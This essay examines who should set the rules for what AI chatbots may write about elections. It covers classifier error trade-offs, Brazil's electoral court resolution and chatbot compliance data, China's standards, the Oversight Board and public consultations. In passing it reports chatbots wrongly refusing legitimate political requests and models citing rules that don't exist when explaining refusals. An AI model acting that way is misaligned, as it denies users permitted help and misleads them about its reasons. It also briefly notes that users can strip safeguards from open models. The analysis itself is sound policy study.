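Fuller's test and Article 19 both suit a system in which someone writes a rule and an official applies it to one case at a time. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues that this picture misdescribes content moderation. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, compares the picture to a Roman emperor deciding a gladiator's fate with his thumb. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) traces how platforms moved from treating each post as a matter of individual right to balancing interests across a whole system. *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek, 2022) criticises regulators for assuming that the best remedy is more procedural rights for users in individual cases.

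Douek wants regulators to look at the decisions companies make before any particular case arises. Her argument fits AI models even better than social networks. When ChatGPT declines to write a leaflet, no employee has read the request. OpenAI made the important decisions earlier, when it chose the training examples and set the sensitivity of its classifiers.

Suppose that in one month people ask a chatbot for 100,000 ordinary campaign speeches, which the policy allows, and 1,000 bulk email jobs, which it forbids. At a strict setting, the provider's classifier blocks 950 of the bulk jobs and wrongly blocks 2% of the speeches, or 2,000. At a looser setting, it blocks 800 bulk jobs and 0.2% of the speeches, or 200. The strict setting therefore blocks 150 more bulk jobs but also 1,800 more speeches, or 12 for each extra job. These numbers are invented, but real providers face the same kind of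 choice. The written policy is identical at both settings, so reading it doesn't reveal which one the provider chose.

Whether a usage policy is proportionate depends partly on its error rates. To judge this, an outsider would need to know how many legitimate requests the system blocks for each harmful one it stops, and whether the mistakes affect one party or language more than others. Even a perfect appeals process wouldn't supply that information, because most people who get a refusal just rephrase the request or give up.

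Appeals still matter under Douek's approach. A provider with a low error rate could wrongly close the council candidate's account ten days before the vote, and the low rate wouldn't help the candidate. Abiri counts genuine review of individual decisions on appeal among the conditions for people to accept the authority behind them, provided the reviewer is impartial and appeals sometimes lead to changes in the rules.

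### The case for private authority

The law professor Nicolas Suzor (2016), in *Digital constitutionalism*, proposed judging platforms by whether their governance is consensual, transparent, equally applied, relatively stable and fairly enforced, and whether it respects human rights. Neither Fuller nor Article 19 requires consent. Defenders of private authority can start from consent too, because it is the basis of freedom of contract. They can argue that nobody has to use ChatGPT, and that a print shop may turn down all political work without a public consultation because its customers can go to another shop. On this view, OpenAI owes the candidate only an honest description of what it sells.

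Providers can also appeal to editorial freedom, an argument that has moral force whatever the courts decide. The people who build a model may not want to help elect somebody they consider dangerous, or any politician at all. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that the First Amendment likely protects a language model's text as an amplified form of human speech, but not as the model's own speech. If the model amplifies what people say, its makers have some claim to decide what they will amplify. Even Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, who think the rules are too strict, accept that companies have freedom of expression.

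Private rules can also deal with speech that a democratic government should leave alone. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* notes that no American precedent treats misinformation in itself as a sufficient reason to restrict speech. There are good reasons for that, but it means the law can't restrict a lot of dishonest campaigning. A company can decline to take part in such campaigning without anyone going to court.

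The best argument for private authority is probably the danger of government authority. The people who run a government have a direct interest in what their opponents can say before the next election. A ministry that approved AI tools for campaigns could favour the ruling party through small technical decisions that few voters would notice. Governments can also impose harsher penalties. If OpenAI misjudges the candidate's leaflet, the candidate loses a writing tool, whereas a prosecutor's mistake may lead to a fine or a trial.

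Finally, several companies can try different rules at once. Since November 2026 a campaign has been able to send disclosed, personalised email with Claude but not with ChatGPT. In a few years researchers may be able to compare the results, which they couldn't do if one law had set the same rule for every company.

### The case against

The comparison with a print shop gets weaker as the number of AI providers falls. Calvet-Bademunt worries that a few providers could influence what millions of people write, for example if Google's Gemini steered Gmail users towards messages that favour certain viewpoints, or Microsoft's Copilot did the same in Word. Candidates can avoid a chatbot more easily than the software they and their staff already write in.

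Candidates also have less choice than the number of brands suggests. If six of ten campaign email tools run on OpenAI's models, three on Anthropic's and one on Google's, a candidate sees ten companies but has only three sets of trained refusals to choose from. Someone who leaves ChatGPT because of a refusal could try several of these tools and get the same refusal each time, without learning why.

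Consent is also weak because the terms are so open-ended. In *The responsibilities of platforms*, Suzor reviewed the terms of fifteen large social media platforms and found that all of them gave the owners broad, unfettered discretion. Accepting terms like these is closer to accepting whatever the company decides later than to agreeing to a rule.

Nobody can vote the rule-makers out, either. This matters more for elections than for most subjects, because elections are how citizens replace the people who govern them. Voters can punish a legislature at the polls for passing a bad campaign law, but they can't do the same to OpenAI if its rule turns out to favour incumbents. The providers also have their own interest in who wins, since the winners will regulate them.

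Abiri separates "thin" legality, which requires rules to be public, stable and consistently applied, from "thick" legality, which requires a political community to write the rules, hear the reasons for them and be able to contest them. Companies can achieve thin legality by themselves. Better procedures make their decisions less arbitrary, but don't justify leaving those decisions to a company. Abiri also warns that a company can win trust by displaying policies and review boards that change little in practice.

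Abiri defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people under a power, that the power is rightful. By that definition the question is partly empirical and requires evidence about what voters and campaigns think of bans like OpenAI's. They might prefer a company's rule to a government's, especially where they distrust the government. But widespread approval wouldn't by itself justify a rule, since the majority might also approve of one that silenced an unpopular minority.

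On balance, the case for private authority holds up well for a company that sells one product among many and publishes its restrictions. It weakens as the company's models spread into other firms' products. It hardly applies to restrictions the company never wrote down, because freedom of contract can't justify a term the customer had no way to read.

### Is inconsistency a defect or a safeguard?

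Fuller's demand for consistency applies within a single legal system. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore have different rules on campaign email without failing his test, just as France and Germany can have different traffic laws. A conflict between OpenAI's main policy and its help-centre article, by contrast, is a defect. Differences between companies may still be a defect, depending on what people are trying to do with the models.

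Differences between providers protect people with legitimate requests against any one company's mistakes. Suppose that five providers' models each wrongly refuse a legitimate request, such as one for a satirical leaflet, 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse is 0.3 to the fifth power, or about one in 400. If all five products run on the same model, the chance stays close to 30%.

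Having several models to try also helps people who want to deceive voters. Suppose each of the five models refuses 95% of requests for texts with a false polling date. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A deceiver needs only one success, so the least careful provider largely determines how well voters are protected. Downloadable models make this worse because users can remove their safeguards.

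Variation among providers' rules is mostly a safeguard when the rules cover truthful persuasion. Reasonable people disagree about whether campaigns should automate their email, and if every provider followed the same rule, a mistake in it could affect them all. For deception about voting, variation is mostly a defect. Hardly anyone defends sending voters to the wrong polling place, so there is little to learn from letting companies try different rules on it.

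Different rules create problems even for honest campaigns. A consultant who follows policy changes will know that Claude allows what ChatGPT forbids, but a first-time candidate may assume after one refusal that other chatbots would refuse too, and write the emails by hand. The protection that different rules offer also depends on people noticing a restriction. A candidate whose chatbot refuses outright can try another, but one who gets a milder leaflet than they asked for may print it without realising that the chatbot held anything back.

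## Who should set the rules?

If companies shouldn't by themselves write the rules for political speech, somebody else has to write or at least check them. Governments, companies and researchers have tried six alternatives, some for chatbots and some for social media. Brazil's electoral court went furthest when it told AI providers in 2026 what their chatbots could say about candidates.

### Brazil's electoral court

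The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (TSE) organises Brazil's elections, writes detailed rules for them and decides the disputes that follow. Three of its seven judges come from the Supreme Court, two come from another high court, and two are lawyers whom Brazil's president picks from a Supreme Court list. The judges unanimously approved the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) on March 2, seven months before the general election.

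Under the resolution, AI providers may not let their systems rank, recommend or prioritise candidates or parties, even if the user asks. The systems also may not give political opinions or favour a candidate "directly or indirectly". A separate rule bans new AI-made or AI-altered content showing a candidate or public figure from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, even if the content is labelled. Read literally, this rule would stop a candidate from posting an AI-dubbed video of their own speech the day before the vote.

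Kassio Nunes Marques, the judge who drafted the resolution, wanted to keep algorithms from interfering with how people decide to vote. The court held a public hearing in February and received 326 contributions on its campaign rules. Anthropic holds no such consultation when it changes its policies. Three Brazilian research and digital rights groups welcomed the chatbot rule but had reservations about other parts of the resolution (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026, *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*).

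But the rule is no clearer than OpenAI's ban on "political campaigning". If the council candidate were running for the state assembly in Bahia and asked ChatGPT for a speech, ChatGPT would arguably break the rule by writing one, because a good campaign speech favours the candidate. The ban on ranking could also cover an AI version of Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, a popular official website that shows voters which parties agree with them most.

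The chatbots didn't obviously change their behaviour after the resolution. When the news agency AFP asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini for the best candidates weeks later, all three ranked them. The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026), which carries AFP's report, adds that the rule sets no specific sanctions. The court could order daily fines, but companies could challenge the amounts.

The institute ITS Rio asked each of seven chatbots roughly a dozen questions before the resolution and again two months after it. Its *Boca de IA* (2026) gives the share of answers that ranked candidates.

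| Chatbot | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |

The average rose from 66% to 78%, but without Meta AI it fell from 77% to 74%. Meta had switched the chatbot to a new model in April and stopped blocking election questions at about the same time. ITS Rio also counted any ranking, whatever the criteria. On that reading, a chatbot that refuses to recommend anyone but lists the candidates by poll results might break the rule. So the figures are good evidence that the resolution had little immediate effect, but poor evidence that chatbots were telling most Brazilians how to vote.

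In an order of July 27, the court then required the largest services to file compliance plans describing their safeguards against vote recommendations, and to show that their usage policies were compatible with electoral law (TSE, 2026). This is a promising division of labour, because the company still writes the policy but has to justify it to a public authority. The court can also order a technical audit to check the company's claims.

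*Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA* (Mendes, 2026) reports that eleven platforms filed plans with the court. OpenAI's plan relies mostly on measures it already had (the Model Spec, usage policies, trained refusals and monitoring) rather than a single filter made for elections. These measures don't fully fit the Brazilian rule. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as objective by default "with the user in control", but the court's ban on recommendations applies even when the user wants one. The plan's main scope also excludes software that other firms build on OpenAI's models, so a campaign-software firm's chatbot could escape the court's review.

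Time was also short. The plans were due on August 16, seven weeks before the first round of voting, and the court had to give companies at least ten working days to answer each request for clarification. MidiaNews' *TSE aperta fiscalização de big techs; tempo e equipe são gargalos* (2026) identified time and staff as the bottlenecks. A company that filed no plan faced public naming, direct demands for information and a bar on registering to carry paid election content. The bar would not affect OpenAI, which already refuses political ads.

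Problems continued into the campaign. In August, the advocacy group Eko found that chatbots made errors about the election and sometimes suggested candidates (Lopes 2026, *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo*). By late September, a project tracking the court's AI cases had found novel interpretations of the rules and difficulties in applying them (Archegas 2026, *Como a Justiça Eleitoral está aplicando as novas regras de IA?*).

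An electoral court also has to rule on people with a direct stake in its decisions. Brazil's electoral court, the TSE, barred former president Jair Bolsonaro from office for spreading false claims about the voting system, and his son Flávio ran for president in 2026. If the court had fined a company because its chatbot praised or criticised Flávio, many voters would have seen the fine as partisan, however well the judges explained it.

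The court's role was easier to defend when it supplied information itself. Its AI assistant, ChatVote, answers practical questions about polling places, registration and the electoral calendar (Senado Notícias' *TSE oferece assistente virtual aos tribunais regionais para orientar eleitores* (2026)), which doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as favouring a candidate.

### Legislatures

Elected legislatures have the best democratic claim to set election rules, because voters can replace them. The narrowest laws forbid a specific deception, such as knowingly sending voters a false polling date. The person who deceives is liable, and a court decides afterwards whether they broke the law. The federal bill that OpenAI supports works roughly this way for fake content about candidates.

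Such laws are slow to pass and leave a lot out. US senators introduced an earlier version of that bill in 2023, and courts have since struck down or limited broader state laws. A narrow ban doesn't address a chatbot that refuses to write a lawful leaflet. But its narrowness is part of its appeal, because a majority that can punish only provable lies about voting has few ways to use the law against its opponents.

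China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 15, 2023, require providers of public services in China to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official set of national values. Models may not produce content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. Providers have this duty before anyone asks a question, and it covers everything the model writes.

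A technical standard issued in February 2024 specifies how to test this. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment, and their providers must file details of their algorithms with the state internet regulator.

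The Chinese standard limits wrongful refusals, a problem that American and European rules mostly leave alone. A model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it should answer. Those questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company can't comply by having its chatbot avoid politics altogether. A democratic regulator could measure both wrongful answers and wrongful refusals without adopting the list of approved opinions.

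The Chinese rules apply to services offered to the public in China, but they can also affect what a model tells users elsewhere. When DeepSeek's models decline to discuss Tiananmen with someone in Chicago, the refusal probably results from a rule that no American legislature could pass.

### Independent review

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known attempt to have outsiders review a company's speech decisions. In 2019 Meta committed $130 million to the trust that funds the Board, and in 2022 it committed another $150 million. The company can't take this money back, but it can decline to add more. Meta chose the first four co-chairs, then worked with them to choose the other early members. Since then the Board has chosen its own new members, whom the trustees formally appoint. The trustees can't remove a member for a decision that Meta dislikes.

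Users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads can appeal to Meta's Oversight Board after they have exhausted the company's own process. Meta must carry out the Board's decision on a post unless doing so could break the law. Meta must also respond to the Board's broader policy advice, but it doesn't have to follow it. In 2023 the Board received nearly 400,000 appeals and issued about 50 decisions, so it can't give most users a remedy and works mainly by setting precedents.

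The Board's model does not fit a private refusal well, because there is no deleted post to restore. The user would have to agree to share the private conversation, and the same request might succeed on a second try. The Board also normally has 90 days to decide a case, and the council candidate's election could be over by then.

A reviewer could do more by ruling on types of request. Suppose the council candidate complains that a chatbot won't write satire about the mayor. The reviewer could run the request several hundred times with different mayors and parties, and decide whether the pattern fits the provider's published policy. If it doesn't, the provider would have to change the model or the policy and repeat the test in public. The reviewer would need access to the company's classifiers and training instructions for this. The Oversight Board lacked this access for its July 2026 study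 of political refusals and couldn't identify what caused them.

That study was led by Nicolas Suzor, the law professor who had earlier proposed standards for judging platforms and is now a Board member. In it, the Oversight Board recommends that AI companies publish and explain their responses to government requests that affect a model's output, from training to deployment. It also recommends that they have a public policy for demands that conflict with human rights law. Disclosing requests is practical, since Google and others have published government removal requests for years. It would be most valuable where a request leaves no other trace, for example if a ministry quietly asked a provider to remove material critical of it from the training data.

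The Oversight Board also wants providers to notify users when a law, a company policy, a formal government request or informal pressure leads to a refusal or shapes an answer, and to name the country and the restriction. A provider could do this fairly easily when a classifier blocks a request under a known rule. It is much harder when the refusal comes from training, because the company may not know the reason. Providers can't trust the model to write the notice either, because models in the Board's own tests often cited rules that didn't seem to exist. To be honest with users, a provider would sometimes have to admit that no written rule explains the refusal.

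AI companies have no obligation to follow any of this. The Board's binding powers cover Meta's social networks, not ChatGPT or Claude. An equivalent body for AI would need several companies to fund it jointly and accept its rulings in advance, so that no single company could cut off its funding over a ruling it disliked.

### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for an AI model. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, kept statements with broad support across different groups of participants, and rewrote them as instructions for training.

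About half of the resulting public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. It put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one small model on each document. The two models were about equally capable and had similar political leanings, but the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on a standard test.

Both were research models. Anthropic's main change to a deployed model came in March 2024, when it added a principle on respecting disability rights to Claude 3's constitution and credited the experiment. That is a modest result for a thousand people's work. The method also favours principles that people agree on, such as "be objective", so a rule on AI-written campaign email may be left out because it divides them.

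OpenAI first gave ten teams grants of $100,000 each to test ways to gather public input. In 2025 it had more than 1,000 people from several countries rank possible answers to sensitive prompts, and found that their choices mostly agreed with its Model Spec. OpenAI used some of the disagreements to revise the document, but it rejected a change that would have let ChatGPT produce more tailored political content, because of the risk of individualised persuasion on a large scale.

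OpenAI asked the public about the question closest to the council candidate's emails, then kept its own rule. That may have been right, since the survey participants weren't responsible for protecting elections. But it shows that OpenAI consulted the public and kept the decision for itself. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, but it doesn't seem to have published a test comparing ChatGPT's answers before and after the revisions.

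A citizens' panel could have more influence if the company promised in advance to adopt its recommendations or publish reasons for rejecting them. The panel would also need a concrete question, such as whether a campaign may send personalised messages that disclose the use of AI. Representation is harder to fix, because a thousand Americans can't speak for voters in Brazil, where people use the same models to ask about a different election.

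### The Munich accord

Twenty companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and X, signed the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. They promised to work on labelling and detecting deceptive content, respond to it on their platforms, share what they learned and tell the public about their efforts.

The accord was attractive because it covered companies whose tools can make fakes as well as those that spread them, and it applied across borders without waiting for dozens of parliaments to pass laws. It was also limited to content that hardly anyone defends, namely convincing fake audio, video and images of candidates or election officials, and fake media that gives voters false information about how to vote.

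The accord was weak in most other respects. Its commitments were voluntary, with no deadlines, common measurements or penalties. It didn't cover written text, such as a chatbot's false answer about a polling date. Midjourney, the maker of a leading image generator, didn't sign. The Brennan Center reviewed the results in early 2025 and found that the companies' public reporting was uneven and hard to verify.

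The International Panel on the Information Environment, whose findings ITS Rio cites, found AI-made content used in disinformation, attacks on reputations or attempts to confuse voters in about 80% of the countries that held competitive elections in 2024. The accord didn't stop such content from appearing, though nobody knows how much more there would have been without it.

Some of the technical work continued. By 2026 OpenAI was adding invisible watermarks as well as signed metadata to its images, and had previewed a public tool for checking them. But the accord was written for one year's elections, and the signatories don't appear to have agreed on a successor for 2026. By then several of the companies had different election policies or none. An industry agreement probably works best for shared technical standards, because every company gains if the others can read its labels. It would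 work less well for disputed rules on campaign email, because differences between providers there are mostly a safeguard.

### User choice

In 2020, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford proposed letting social media users choose among independent "middleware" services that filter and rank their feeds. Platforms would lose some of their power over political debate without governments gaining it. The equivalent in a chatbot is a set of user controls. One user might ask for no political opinions, another for blunt ones, and a third for a critic who argues against their views.

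Letting users set the rules suits choices that mainly affect the person who makes them. If an adult in Bahia wants a chatbot to compare the candidates and recommend one, it isn't obvious why a company or a court should stop them. The usual objection is that people will choose a chatbot that flatters them, and some will, but a provider can start everyone on a balanced setting and make it clear when they have left it.

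Open weights give users much more control, because users can retrain the model instead of only adjusting its settings. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China. The original refusals followed Chinese rules, and Perplexity undid many of them without asking DeepSeek or Beijing. Few people could retrain the model themselves, but anyone with suitable computers could then download Perplexity's version.

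Letting users choose an AI model's settings also lets someone remove its refusal to write false polling dates. User choice fails whenever the output mainly affects other people, because the voters who receive the message didn't choose the settings. It also isn't a way to decide whether a campaign may profile those voters. Someone has to set rules on these questions that bind the user.

### How the options compare

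The cases suggest that different parties should set different types of rules. Lawmakers are best placed to ban provable deception about voting, and electoral authorities can supply the correct information and check how companies handle it. Providers can keep deciding whether to help with truthful persuasion, as long as an outside reviewer can test their models and publish the results. Users can decide how opinionated their own chatbot is.

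The scores below are judgments based on these cases. "Accountability" means the people affected can find out who made a rule, contest it and eventually change it. The first row shows the current system for comparison.

| Who sets the rules | Accountability | Expertise | Speed | Independence from government | Reach across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider alone | Low: voters can't remove it | High on models, mixed on elections | High: weeks | Medium: governments regulate it and buy from it | High |
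| Electoral authority (Brazil) | Medium: hearings and published reasons, but unelected judges | High on elections, limited on models | Medium: months | Medium: depends on how judges are appointed | Low: one country, though foreign companies must comply |
| Legislature with a narrow deception ban | High: elections and courts | Medium | Low: often years | Low, though courts limit abuse | Low |
| State duty on all content (China) | Low: no competitive elections | High on testing models | Medium | None | Medium: refusals travel with the model |
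| Independent reviewer (Oversight Board) | Medium: published reasons, but company money | High on speech, limited on models | Low for single cases | High | High if companies agree |
| Public panel | Medium: broad input, but the company decides | Low without briefing | Medium: months | High | Low unless many countries take part |
| Industry accord (Munich) | Low: no penalties or common reporting | High | High to sign, uncertain to carry out | Medium | High |
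| User choice | High for the user, low for everyone else | Varies widely | High | High | High |
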